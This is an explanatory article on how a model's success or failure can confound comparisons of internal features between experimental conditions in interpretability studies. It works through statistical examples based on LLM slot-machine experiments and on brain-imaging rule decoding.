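# Confounding between outcome and manipulated condition in interpretability studies

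## How a feature of the outcome can look like a feature of the condition

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between input and output. Many interpretability experiments use a design from psychology and medicine. Researchers run a language model under two conditions, such as two prompts or two sets of rules for a game, record the numbers the model computes along the way, and look for internal features that differ. They can easily mistake any feature they find for the model's representation of the condition.

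Two influences are confounded when they vary together, so that a comparison meant to measure one also reflects the other. A condition that changes a model's internals usually changes its behaviour too, and often changes how frequently it succeeds or fails. A feature that tracks failure will then be more active in whichever condition produces more failures, and can be mistaken for a feature that tracks the condition.

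### Activations, features and tests

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. The activation at a given layer and token is the list of numbers, typically a few thousand, that the model computes there. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a subspace of the space of possible activations. In the simplest case, the subspace is a single direction, and the feature is active to the extent that the activation points that way. Whether the direction matches any human concept has to be tested separately.

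Researchers often get directions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network made up of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation into a long list of coefficients, most of them zero, and the decoder adds up the corresponding directions to rebuild the activation. Training optimizes for accurate rebuilding and sparsity. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that recovering a particular underlying structure is a different goal from either.

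A readout, or probe, is a simple model that predicts a label from activations. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used one of the simplest kinds. They averaged a model's activations over questions it later answered correctly, subtracted the average over questions it got wrong, and scored new activations by their position along the resulting direction. A readout that works shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

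Researchers edit activations to learn how features are used. Steering adds a multiple of a direction, and patching replaces part of an activation with the corresponding part from another prompt. Most work on SAE features makes these edits only after finding the features. As *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) puts it, "discovery is observational, yet use is interventional". Lamsiyah and colleagues give the example of sentiment. A feature may predict a text's sentiment, be useful for steering sentiment, or represent the model's own judgement of sentiment, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

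### A worked example

Suppose a feature equals 1 in every run that ends in failure and 0 in every run that ends in success, and depends on nothing else. Suppose also that 72.3% of runs fail under condition A and 0.4% under condition B. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) reports these bankruptcy rates for LLaMA-3.1-8B playing a simulated slot machine with freely chosen bets (A) and with fixed bets (B).

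The feature's average in each condition is its value on failures times the failure rate, plus its value on successes times the success rate:

- Condition A: 1 × 0.723 + 0 × 0.277 = 0.723
- Condition B: 1 × 0.004 + 0 × 0.996 = 0.004

The feature's average value differs by 0.719 between the two conditions, out of a maximum possible difference of 1. With 1,600 runs per condition, the number behind the real bankruptcy rates, this difference is more than 60 standard errors from zero. If the two conditions were equally common, guessing "condition A" whenever the feature was on and "condition B" otherwise would be right about 86% of the time. But the feature adds no information about the condition once the outcome is known, because under both conditions it is 1 for every failure and 0 for every success.

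A little algebra shows why the comparison of averages cannot catch this. Suppose a feature's activation rises by *a* under condition A and by *b* when the run fails. The difference between conditions is then

difference = *a* + 0.719*b*

which is one equation with two unknowns. A pure outcome feature (*a* = 0, *b* = 1) produces a difference of 0.719, but so does a pure condition feature (*a* = 0.719, *b* = 0), and so does an even mixture (*a* ≈ 0.36, *b* = 0.5). Worse, a researcher who ranks features by the size of the difference would put the pure outcome feature ahead of a genuine condition feature with *a* = 0.3.

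The obvious remedy is to compare the conditions among failures only. At these rates, though, 1,600 runs under condition B contain about six failures.

### Four causal structures

A hypothetical cookery school randomly assigns its students to gas or electric stoves. The type of stove is the condition, and whether dinner burns is the outcome. Dinner burns more often on gas. An inspector who knows nothing about cooking takes readings in every kitchen and looks for any that correlate with gas stoves.

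Some readings depend directly on the type of stove. Kitchens with gas stoves smell faintly of gas whether or not dinner burns. The equivalent in a language model would be a feature that is active whenever the prompt contains a certain instruction. Most researchers hope they have found this kind of feature.

The smoke alarm also goes off more often in the gas kitchens, because dinners burn more often there and burnt dinners make smoke. The alarm detects smoke, so a burnt dinner sets it off in an electric kitchen too. As in the worked example, the condition changes the outcome, and the reading reflects the outcome.

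Pan temperature is a different case because it carries the stove's influence on the outcome. The gas flame makes the pan hotter, and the hot pan burns the dinner. To an inspector who only takes readings, the pan and the alarm look alike, because both readings are associated with gas and with burnt dinners. An intervention distinguishes them, since cooling the pan saves the dinner and taking the battery out of the alarm does not. Steering and patching are attempts at the same test. When Lee and colleagues pushed their gambling models' activations along the direction their readout used to detect risky betting, the wager did not change. It did change when they used a direction built from the contrast between bold and cautious bets.

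Finally, some students are distracted, so they both forget the salt and burn the dinner. Missing salt then goes with burnt dinners in every kitchen, although neither causes the other. The inspector cannot measure distraction. In a language model, the unmeasured trait might be the difficulty of a question or a wrong turn early in the generated text. Joshi and colleagues describe a version of this inside the network, where an activation may predict refusal because an earlier layer encodes some other concept that affects both.

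Unlike in the other cases, if the school assigns stoves at random, salt will be missing equally often in gas and electric kitchens overall, because both will have the same share of distracted students. The rates will differ if the school gives the gas stoves to beginners.

### Three senses of "outcome"

The smoke alarm example works because the dinner burns before the alarm sounds. Events in language-model experiments do not always occur in that order. "Outcome" can refer to three situations, which permit different causal structures.

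Sometimes the outcome is already visible in the model's context. In a gambling game, for example, the model is shown its new balance after a lost round. From then on, the loss is part of the input and can cause activations like any other input. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, describe the same loop in brain experiments, where a stimulus is followed by brain activity, then a response, then a new stimulus.

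At other moments the model is choosing the outcome, such as at the token where it places a bet or calls a tool. Features active there may help cause the outcome. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a linear readout to predict whether a reasoning model would call a tool, in some cases before it had produced any reasoning. Steering along the decision direction flipped the behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The direction therefore has some influence on the choice, though not much at the low end of that range.

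Sometimes the activation is measured before the outcome occurs, for example when the model has read a question but has not begun to answer. The outcome then cannot have caused the activation, because standard language models use causal masking. As *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) sets out formally, what the model computes at a position depends only on the inputs up to that position. A bankruptcy in round 20 therefore cannot affect an activation in round 3.

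Activations can still predict the bankruptcy before it happens, even though the bankruptcy cannot affect them. Wu and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can come to hold information about later text. It may compute features that are useful only later (pre-caching), or the features it needs now may also be useful later (breadcrumbs). They trained models without the part of the training signal that rewards preparation. Small language models lost little, which favours breadcrumbs, while pre-caching mattered more at 2.8 billion parameters. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports that in the model Gemma 2, pre-cached features contribute less to predicting tokens several steps ahead than features with an immediate use do.

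A model's activations before its first output token can predict quite well whether it will solve a problem. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained readouts on these activations in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*. For GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics, the AUC (the chance that the readout ranks a random success above a random failure) was 0.78 with little reasoning and 0.64 with a lot, while the share of solved problems rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. A more flexible readout reached 0.76 with a lot of reasoning, so much of the signal was probably still there in a more complex form.

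It is less clear what the readouts pick up. On a set of competition problems, Lugoloobi and colleagues could predict difficulty for human students from the model's activations (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) much better than they could predict the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64). An apparent feature for the model's upcoming failure may therefore be closer to a feature for question difficulty. Similarly, the direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues learned from trivia questions predicted correct answers about cities and birth years but was of little use on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. A general signal that the model is about to answer correctly would probably have worked on both.

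If the outcome has not happened yet, an "outcome feature" must be a feature of something earlier that is correlated with failure, such as a hard question or a shrinking balance. The condition also changes that earlier thing, so the arithmetic of the worked example still applies.

Researchers can also mistake a choice the model is making now for one it will make later. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, studied written reasoning that considers several candidate answers. At the token just before the text named a wrong candidate, they fitted one readout to the name about to appear and another to the eventual final answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, the readout for the upcoming name was right 96.6% of the time, against 23.4% for guessing. The readout for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% for guessing. A researcher who used only the final-answer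 readout, and applied it just before the model wrote that answer, would have seen high accuracy and might have concluded that the model had decided long before. With Qwen3-8B on a different task, the final answer was easier to read than the upcoming name, but the model, task, positions and type of readout all changed at once, so it is unclear which change reversed the order.

### What randomising the condition guarantees

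Weichwald and colleagues start from the principle that if a stimulus and a brain feature vary together, then the stimulus causes the feature, the feature causes the stimulus, or something else causes both. Setting the stimulus at random rules out the last two, so any feature that reliably differs between stimuli is an effect of the stimulus. The same argument applies to language models. In the worked example, condition A does raise the feature, and the 0.719 is not due to chance.

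The guarantee covers the total effect and does not separate direct effects from indirect ones. Weichwald and colleagues faced this limit in their own recordings of 18 people who alternately rested and planned an arm movement. Comparing the recordings under the two instructions showed which brain rhythms the instruction affected. They needed a second analysis to argue that some regions responded only because other regions had. That analysis tested which rhythms still helped to identify the instruction once the others were known.

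To conclude that a feature represents the condition because the condition affects it, one must assume that no other consequence of the condition produces the difference. Joshi and colleagues give a parallel example. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a method can find a direction that follows the change, but that direction won't represent either one separately. Condition and failure come close to changing together here, with failure rates of 72.3% in one condition and 0.4% in the other. Papers seldom state such assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten deliberately chosen interpretability papers and found that none had a section devoted to these assumptions.

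Randomisation protects only the randomised variable from confounding. *Causal and anti-causal learning in pattern recognition for neuroimaging* (2015) contrasts playing a sound to a person's left or right ear, which an experimenter can decide by coin toss, with recording whether the person moves the left or right hand, which the person decides. Success and failure are like the hand movement, because the experimenter records them but does not assign them. In a table that crosses condition with outcome, the experimenter controls only the condition, even though the table looks like a design with two factors.

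Some conditions, such as a speaker's first language, cannot be randomised. Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026), in *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, looked for directions that mark first language inside automatic graders of spoken English. Dutch speakers in their data averaged 4.46 on a scale from 0 to 6, while everyone else averaged 3.64. A direction that separates Dutch speakers from the rest could easily be, in part, a direction for speaking English well.

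The remedy of comparing conditions within one outcome can introduce its own bias. Holding fixed a variable on the path from cause to effect leaves only the effects that take some other route, as the textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) explains. But the outcome is a post-treatment variable, one that the condition can change, so selecting on it undoes the randomisation. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) uses survival as its example. If a treatment saves weak patients who would otherwise have died, the survivors in the treated group include more weak patients than those in the control group, so the two groups of survivors are no longer comparable.

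The cookery school shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose one student in ten is distracted and forgets the salt. Electric stoves burn dinner only for distracted students, while gas stoves burn it for all distracted students and half of the attentive ones. Every burnt dinner from an electric stove then lacks salt, compared with 18% of those from gas stoves, even though the stove has no effect on salting. For the same reason, a feature that tracks an unmeasured trait of the run can differ between conditions when only failed runs are compared. A researcher who has held the outcome fixed may then mistake it for a feature of the condition.

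## What two-way and interaction analysis of variance can separate

A single difference between two conditions cannot separate a condition feature from an outcome feature. Splitting each condition by outcome gives four averages to compare. In the slot-machine experiment by Lee and colleagues, a researcher could average a feature separately over games that ended in bankruptcy and games that did not, under both fixed and variable betting. Two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA) is the standard method for this comparison. It divides the variation in a measurement among two factors, their interaction and leftover noise.

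ANOVA can distinguish the two kinds of feature if all four groups are reasonably large and nothing unmeasured affects both the outcome and the feature. In the slot-machine data, at least one group is far too small, and randomising the condition does not rule out an unmeasured common cause.

### The model and its tests

For each run, the model is

activation = mean + condition + outcome + condition × outcome + error

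Let *m* be the average activation in fixed-bet games that stay solvent. The four cell means are then

- fixed betting, solvent: *m*
- fixed betting, bankrupt: *m* + *b*
- variable betting, solvent: *m* + *a*
- variable betting, bankrupt: *m* + *a* + *b* + *c*

As in the earlier worked example, *a* is the effect of variable betting and *b* is the effect of bankruptcy. The new term *c* is the interaction, the amount by which the effect of bankruptcy differs between the two betting rules. The error is the variation between runs in the same cell, and its standard deviation (the error SD) is a convenient unit for the other terms.

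Each F-test fits the model with and without one term and compares the fits. F is the extra variation that the term explains, divided by the error variance. If the term's true effect is zero, F averages about 1. When both factors have two levels, F is the squared ratio of an estimate to its standard error, and with thousands of runs a value above 3.84 gives p < 0.05.

The interaction test comes first because the interpretation of the other two tests depends on its result. It checks whether bankruptcy shifts the feature equally under both betting rules. If it does (*c* = 0), the condition test compares the feature between betting rules among games with the same outcome, and the outcome test compares it between outcomes under the same rule. If *c* is not zero, the condition effect is *a* among solvent games and *a* + *c* among bankrupt ones, and the "main effect" is the average of the two.

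The table below shows five simple patterns. The last column gives the difference between the two betting rules without splitting by outcome, at LLaMA-3.1-8B's bankruptcy rates.

| Feature | Fixed, solvent | Fixed, bankrupt | Variable, solvent | Variable, bankrupt | Unsplit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Outcome only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Both, added together | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.72 |
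| Bankruptcy under variable betting only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Crossing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |

These patterns are easy to tell apart when the cell means are accurate. Within each outcome, the mean of a condition feature differs between betting rules, while the mean of a pure outcome feature does not. The crossing feature has no main effect of outcome or betting rule when the two levels of the other factor are weighted equally, so a search for main effects would miss it.

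The second and fourth rows differ in only one cell, fixed betting with bankruptcy. That cell is the problem.

### What the slot-machine counts allow

The counts in the first two rows below are the published bankruptcy percentages multiplied by the 1,600 games under each betting rule. Lee and colleagues do not report these counts or the results calculated from them.

| Design | Fixed, bankrupt | Fixed, solvent | Variable, bankrupt | Variable, solvent | Standard error of the interaction |
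|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 7 | 1,593 | 1,157 | 443 | 0.38 error SDs |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0 | 1,600 | 87 | 1,513 | no estimate possible |
| Balanced, same total | 800 | 800 | 800 | 800 | 0.07 error SDs |

The first consequence of such unequal cells is that the results depend on the order in which terms are entered. Many programs, including the default ANOVA in R, add terms one at a time and credit each only with variation that the earlier terms did not explain. Condition and outcome overlap heavily here, so whichever is entered first is credited with the variation they share.

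The feature from the earlier worked example is 1 in bankrupt LLaMA games and 0 in the rest. Since 36.4% of all games end in bankruptcy, its total variance is 0.364 × 0.636 = 0.231. Its mean differs by 0.719 between the two betting rules, which accounts for a variance of 0.719² / 4 = 0.129. Condition therefore accounts for 56% of the variance if it enters first and none if it enters after outcome. Likewise, outcome accounts for 56% of the variance in a pure condition feature if it enters first and none if it enters second. With four cells of 800, the variance explained by condition and outcome does not overlap, so the order makes no difference.

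A common convention credits each factor only with the variance it explains beyond what the other explains. For the pure outcome feature, that gives 44% to outcome, none to condition, and the shared 56% to neither. This is the right convention for finding condition effects that the outcome cannot account for. Readers can conclude very little from a large F for condition unless the paper says what else was already in the model.

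The interaction is harder to estimate. Its standard error, in error SDs, is the square root of 1/7 + 1/1,593 + 1/1,157 + 1/443, or 0.38. Almost all of it comes from the cell with seven games. A balanced design would reach the same precision with about 109 games in total, so the other 3,000 or so add almost no precision to this estimate. An interaction would have to be at least 1.07 error SDs to have an 80% chance of being detected at p < 0.05, compared with 0.20 in a balanced design with all 3,200 games.

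Dropping the interaction and fitting only *a* and *b* reduces the standard error for condition to 0.05. But the fitted condition effect is then a weighted average of the differences between conditions among solvent games and among bankrupt games, with 98% of the weight on the solvent games. Suppose the feature is active only when the model goes bankrupt under variable betting, the fourth row of the table of patterns. The simplified model would estimate a condition effect of 0.02 and an outcome effect of 0.98. A researcher would then misclassify the feature as a pure bankruptcy feature, and the small standard error would not reveal the mistake.

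Gemma-2-9B never went bankrupt under fixed betting, which leaves only three cell means to estimate four unknowns. More data in the other cells cannot show what the feature would do in a bankrupt fixed-bet game. Software often drops the interaction and prints the rest of the table as usual, so the result depends on the untested assumption that *c* is zero. Three of the four commercial models that Lee and colleagues tested (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude-3.5-Haiku) have the same empty cell.

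Gemma's lower bankruptcy rate weakens the confounding. Condition would explain only 2.8% of the variance in a feature that encodes only outcome, even if condition were entered first. But with 3,200 games, that gives an F of about 92, so a significance test would flag the feature as affected by condition.

Recording the activation at every round would add data points but not independent games. At \$10 a round, starting from \$100, a game that ends in bankruptcy lasts at least ten rounds, so LLaMA's seven such games would supply 70 or more activations. Rounds of one game share a prompt, a history and a run of luck, so treating them as independent makes the estimated error too small. Lee and colleagues avoided this in their behavioural analysis, which covered 57,797 variable-bet rounds from 3,200 games by Gemma and LLaMA, by resampling whole games to compute their intervals. At 18 rounds per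 game and an assumed correlation of 0.5 between rounds, standard errors that ignored the grouping would be too small by a factor of about three.

### Adjusting for the outcome can create a false effect

The advice so far has been to include the outcome in the model and look at what the condition adds. That works for the smoke alarm example but not for the missing salt example, where an ANOVA is no safer than comparing only the burnt dinners.

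Suppose half of all runs are bold, for reasons that have nothing to do with the betting rule, and a feature equals 1 in bold runs and 0 in the rest. Nobody fails under fixed betting. Under variable betting, exactly the bold runs fail. The cell means are then

- fixed betting, solvent: 0.5 (bold and cautious runs mixed)
- variable betting, solvent: 0 (cautious runs only)
- variable betting, bankrupt: 1 (bold runs only)

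The feature averages 0.5 under both rules, so a plain comparison of averages correctly shows that the condition has no effect on it. Comparing only the solvent runs shows a spurious difference of half the feature's range. With 1,600 runs per rule, an ANOVA that enters outcome first would attribute a sixth of the variance to condition, with an F above 1,000. If seven of the bold runs had failed under fixed betting, filling the empty cell, the ANOVA would also show a spurious interaction of about 0.5.

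Statisticians have warned for decades about adjusting for a variable that the treatment has affected, and Paul Rosenbaum worked out the consequences in 1984. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, describe three ways in which social scientists do this, often without noticing. The first is to control for such a variable in a statistical model, as interpretability researchers do when they enter the outcome in an ANOVA. The second is to drop observations because of it, which happens when researchers discard runs whose answers a program could not parse, if the condition affects how often parsing fails. The third is to analyse a subset that the variable defines, such as failed runs only.

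In 2002 Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed an approach to this problem called principal stratification, which sorts units by what would happen to them under both conditions. Some runs would fail under either betting rule, some under neither, and some only under variable betting. A run's type does not depend on the rule it actually gets, so comparing conditions within a type is fair. Runs with the same observed outcome can be of different types, so comparing conditions among those runs may not be fair.

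The LLaMA counts show how bad the mixing could be. If no run would fail under fixed betting but survive variable betting, then 27.7% of runs would survive both rules and 71.9% would fail only under variable betting. All the solvent variable-bet games would then be runs that survive both rules, while 72% of the solvent fixed-bet games would be runs that fail under variable betting. A feature that only marked runs liable to fail under variable betting would differ by 0.72 between the two solvent groups, the same size as the false difference that splitting by outcome was meant to remove.

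Coppock (2019) discusses a much milder case. Election officials received emails asking how to vote, signed with either Latino or non-Latino white names. They answered 64.8% of the emails with Latino names and 70.5% of those with white names, and the researchers then compared how friendly the replies were. Only officials who reply have a reply to rate, and the name affects who replies. Under the corresponding assumption that nobody answers only the Latino name, at most 8% of those who answered the white name would have ignored the Latino one. If 8% is enough to worry about, the comparison should not be taken at face value when the figure is 72%.

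Prompt length in Lee and colleagues' data is a real counterpart to the invented trait of boldness. Their prompts combine up to five optional modules, such as an instruction to set a target or to maximise reward. Pooled over four models, including LLaMA and Gemma, bankruptcy under variable betting rises from 11.5% with no modules to 59.0% with all five. The solvent variable-bet games therefore include fewer than half as many with the fullest prompt as with the barest one. Under fixed betting, almost every game stays solvent, so these two prompts are about equally common among the solvent games. A feature that tracked only prompt length would therefore differ between betting rules among solvent games.

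The prompt is easy to deal with. The experimenters chose it and the betting rule cannot change it, so an ANOVA can safely include it as a factor. Luck on the first few spins is harder to deal with because it can affect both bankruptcy and anything the model computes about its balance.

The general remedy is to measure traits before the condition can affect them. Blackwell and colleagues describe a dilemma this creates in survey experiments. Asking about a trait beforehand can prime people and change how they respond, but asking afterwards can bias the comparison if the treatment has changed the trait. With a language model, an experimenter can avoid this dilemma by measuring the trait on one copy of a run and doing the experiment on another, so that the measurement doesn't affect the experiment. In a question-answering task, if the question comes before the instruction that varies, causal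 masking ensures that activations on the question's tokens cannot depend on that instruction. An experimenter can also run the same prompt and random seed under both conditions and see which runs fail in both, although the runs are less closely matched once they produce different text.

Without such measurements, a researcher has only the unadjusted comparison, which mixes direct and indirect effects of the condition, and the adjusted one, which can pick up a trait. A feature can differ in both comparisons even if the condition has no direct effect on it. In the boldness example, a feature that adds 1 for failure and subtracts 0.5 for boldness is higher under variable betting by 0.5 overall and by 0.25 among solvent runs, yet the betting rule has no direct effect on it. The adjusted comparison isolates a direct effect only if nothing left out of the model affects both the outcome and the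 feature, which an F-test cannot check.

### Scales and features that are mostly zero

Two factors interact when their effects are not additive, and this can depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose a feature's average activation is 1 in solvent fixed-bet games, 3 in bankrupt fixed-bet games, 3 in solvent variable-bet games and 7 in bankrupt variable-bet games. Bankruptcy adds 2 under fixed betting and 4 under variable betting, so there is an interaction. If each activation is replaced by the base-2 logarithm of one plus the activation, the four values become 1, 2, 2 and 3. Bankruptcy then adds 1 under both rules, so there is no interaction.

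In 1978 the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus pointed out, about memory experiments, that some interactions disappear when the measurement scale is transformed in a way that preserves order. Claims based on those interactions need a reason to prefer one scale. The crossing pattern remains under any such transformation, because bankruptcy raises the feature's value under one rule and lowers it under the other.

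Interpretability researchers use both raw and logarithmic scales. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) compares SAE features across four classes of text in the model Gemma 3 4B, using the logarithm of one plus the activation. The raw scale has one advantage for measuring an interaction, because the SAE's decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its raw activation, so raw differences correspond to differences in the reconstructed model activation. But a few very large values can dominate a raw average.

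The SAE can also create an interaction, because its encoder sets weak signals to zero. Suppose the signal before that step is −2 in solvent fixed-bet games, and that variable betting and bankruptcy each add 1.5. The signal is then −0.5 with either one alone and 1 with both, so the effects are additive. After the encoder replaces the negative values with zero, only bankrupt variable-bet games have a nonzero value, which looks like a feature that detects bankruptcy under variable betting specifically. Rescaling the output cannot undo this, because the differences among the zeros are lost. Checking the signal before the cut-off would show whether this had happened.

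Zeros cause a second problem, because the F-test assumes that errors are roughly bell-shaped or that every cell is large enough for its average to have a roughly bell-shaped distribution. LLaMA's seven bankrupt fixed-bet games are too few for that. Imagine a feature that fires in a random 1% of games, always with the value 1, regardless of betting rule or outcome. If it fires in at least one of those seven games, the cell's average rises to at least 0.14 and the interaction comes out about 3.5 standard errors from zero. The F-test then gives a p-value near 0.0005, although the chance of this happening is 6.8%.

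The number of features makes this much worse, because the SAE that Lee and colleagues used for LLaMA has 32,768 per layer. Testing them all at p < 0.05 would yield about 1,600 false positives per layer even if every p-value were correct, so researchers normally apply a correction. The strictest common one, Bonferroni, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. But these corrections assume that the p-values are correct. If all 32,768 features behaved like the one just described, about 67 would fire in two or more of the seven games and pass even Bonferroni. More than 2,000 would pass a less strict correction that controls the expected share of false discoveries.

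One defence is to ignore rare features. *Falsehood and Impossibility* requires a feature to fire on at least 5% of the examples in the class it is meant to mark, and presents its selection as exploration, without p-values. A 5% threshold helps but would not be enough here. A feature that fires at random in 5% of games has a 4.4% chance of firing in two or more of the seven, yet the F-test gives that result a p-value of about 0.005. Shuffling the outcome labels among games with the same betting rule is a more reliable way to test whether the feature goes with bankruptcy under that rule, because it doesn't assume how the errors are distributed.

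For features that fire often enough, the F-test is accurate but has low power. To pass a Bonferroni correction across one layer, an estimate must be at least 4.8 standard errors from zero. With LLaMA's cell sizes, an interaction would have to be about 2.2 error standard deviations to have an 80% chance of passing, compared with 0.4 in the balanced design.

### Comparing two verdicts

Many researchers skip the interaction test and run two simpler tests of whether a feature differs between bankrupt and solvent games, one under variable betting and one under fixed betting. If only the variable-betting test is significant, they conclude that the feature tracks bankruptcy only when the model chooses its own bets.

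Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, explain why it is wrong to conclude that two effects differ because one is significant and the other is not. One effect may have p = 0.049 and the other p = 0.051, which would not show that they differ. That claim needs a test of the interaction, which is the difference between the two effects.

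Nieuwenhuis and colleagues also counted how often neuroscientists make this mistake. Of 513 articles from five leading journals, 157 compared two effects. The interaction was tested in 78 of these, while the other 79 at least once compared only whether each effect was significant on its own. In about a third of the incorrect cases, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues were convinced that the missing test would have been significant anyway, and in the rest they could not tell. A further 120 articles in cellular and molecular neuroscience contained at least 25 instances of the error and no correct test.

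Unequal cell sizes make the error very likely. Suppose bankruptcy raises a feature by 0.5 error SDs under both betting rules, so there is no interaction. The estimate will typically be about nine standard errors from zero in LLaMA's variable-bet games, but only 1.3 in its fixed-bet games, which gives p = 0.19. About three times in four, the variable-bet test will be significant and the fixed-bet test will not, even though the effects are identical. This result is easily misread as evidence that free betting creates a special representation of failure.

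It would also be a mistake to read a non-significant interaction in these data as proof that the feature responds the same way to all bankruptcies. The 95% interval extends about 0.75 error SDs on either side of the estimate, and seven games are too few to support that conclusion.

The same reasoning applies to claims about location. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues found the error in papers that called an effect specific to one brain area because it was significant there and not elsewhere. The claim that a feature appears in layer 28 of a language model but not in layer 20 likewise needs a test that compares the two layers directly.

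### Designs in which the experimenter sets both factors

Most of these difficulties disappear when researchers assign both factors, as in the experiments ANOVA was designed for. The researchers can then make the cells equal in size, and random assignment keeps unmeasured traits from confounding the two main effects or the interaction.

Analysis of variance separates effects most cleanly when the experiment sets the internal features themselves. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) studies how much of a model's behaviour depends on SAE features acting together. Its method keeps or removes each feature independently at random, with the same probability of keeping each one, and measures the resulting behaviour. Because the choices are independent, the features' individual effects don't explain overlapping variance. The paper proves that the variance in behaviour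 that individual feature effects cannot explain is exactly the variance due to interactions. It also measures how much of this interaction variance comes from pairs of features.

Even here, the variance shares depend on the design. Suppose a behaviour occurs only if two features are both present. If the experimenter keeps each feature half the time, the variance of the behaviour is 3/16. Each feature alone explains 1/16 and the interaction explains the remaining 1/16, or a third of the total. If the experimenter keeps each feature 90% of the time, the interaction's share falls to about 5%, although the model is the same. An interaction's share of the variance, including in the slot machine example, therefore means little without the cell frequencies.

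In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) studies features in OpenLLaMA-3B that represent combinations of concepts, using texts that cross formality (formal or informal) with emotion (emotional or neutral). Among 7,500 candidate features, Claflin selected number 4022 because its activation differed most across the four kinds of text (F = 26.72). He then set that feature to several fixed strengths and measured the change in the model's scores for four groups of words, with "therefore" in the formal, unemotional group and "totally" in the casual, emotional one. The interaction of formality and emotion was significant (F = 5.06, p = 0.027).

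This design avoids the confounding that affects the slot machine, since the model's success or failure is not a factor. However, the interaction is modest and was measured on output scores rather than activations, for a feature that Claflin chose as the most responsive of thousands. The evidence that the interaction is specific to feature 4022 is also weak, because it rests on another feature, number 1113, showing no significant pattern (p > 0.18). Establishing that the two features differ would require testing them directly against each other.

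Very few studies, if any, seem to run an ANOVA on a language model's activations with the model's own outcome as a factor. The slot-machine experiment does, however, fully cross betting rule with prompt composition. Lee and colleagues combined the two betting rules with all 32 subsets of the five prompt modules and ran 50 games of each combination. Half of the prompts include the goal-setting module, so crossing betting rule with that module gives four cells of 800 games, the balanced design in the table above. A researcher could use the activations to test whether goal-setting changes a feature more when the model can choose its bets, with a standard error of 0.07 error SDs. That test concerns the total effect of both factors, including any effects through bankruptcy.

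Experimenters can sometimes set the outcome as well. The slot-machine prompt lists the balance and the last five rounds, so an experimenter could write 800 near-ruined and 800 healthy histories under each betting rule and record activations as the model reads them. This would separate the betting rule from losses already visible in the context, but it would not work for an outcome the model is still choosing. The invented histories might also be unlike any the model would reach by itself, especially those showing near-ruin under fixed betting.

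A simpler option is to use a condition that doesn't change the failure rate. Lee and colleagues also ran an investment game in which some prompts told the model to set itself a target. Gemma went bankrupt in 10.6% of games without that instruction and 10.9% with it, with 800 games in each group. If there is no interaction, the unsplit difference for any feature is then *a* + 0.0025*b*, compared with *a* + 0.719*b* for LLaMA's slot machine. Bankruptcy contributes so little that there is no need to adjust for it, which would risk selecting on a trait. The condition can still change other behavior, however. With the instruction, Gemma raised its target during play in 35.2% of games, which could not happen without a target, so a feature that differed between the two sets of prompts might track the moving target rather than the instruction itself.

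## Rule decoding and reaction time in brain imaging

Neuroscientists argued over a version of this problem in 2013 and 2014, with reaction time as the outcome instead of bankruptcy. An experimenter can tell a person in a brain scanner which rule to follow, but cannot set how long that person takes to respond. If one rule is harder than the other, any brain activity related to effort will differ between them, and a researcher can mistake that activity for a representation of the rule.

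Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that track the activity of nearby neurons. The image is divided into small cubes called voxels, each with one value at each moment. A conventional analysis estimates how much more active each voxel, taken separately, is in one condition than in the other. Decoding, or multivariate pattern analysis, trains a readout (a decoder) to identify the condition from many voxels together. It often detects differences that the conventional analysis misses.

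Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013), in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis*, studied rules that link stimuli to responses, such as pressing the left button for a face and the right button for a house, or the reverse. Several groups had recently reported decoding such rules from the prefrontal cortex, and their own scans seemed to confirm this. A decoder could identify which rule a participant was following, while the conventional analysis showed no difference between the rules. Todd and colleagues suspected that the decoder was detecting how hard each participant found each rule.

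### Why the differences did not cancel

On average, the participants were about equally fast under both rules. Individual participants were faster under one rule than the other, but the faster rule varied from person to person.

Experimenters normally expect differences like this to cancel across the group. For example, half the participants might learn rule A first and the other half rule B, so that extra practice benefits both rules equally. This works for the conventional analysis, which averages a signed difference from each person. Decoding studies usually average each person's decoding accuracy instead, which has no sign, so differences in opposite directions don't cancel.

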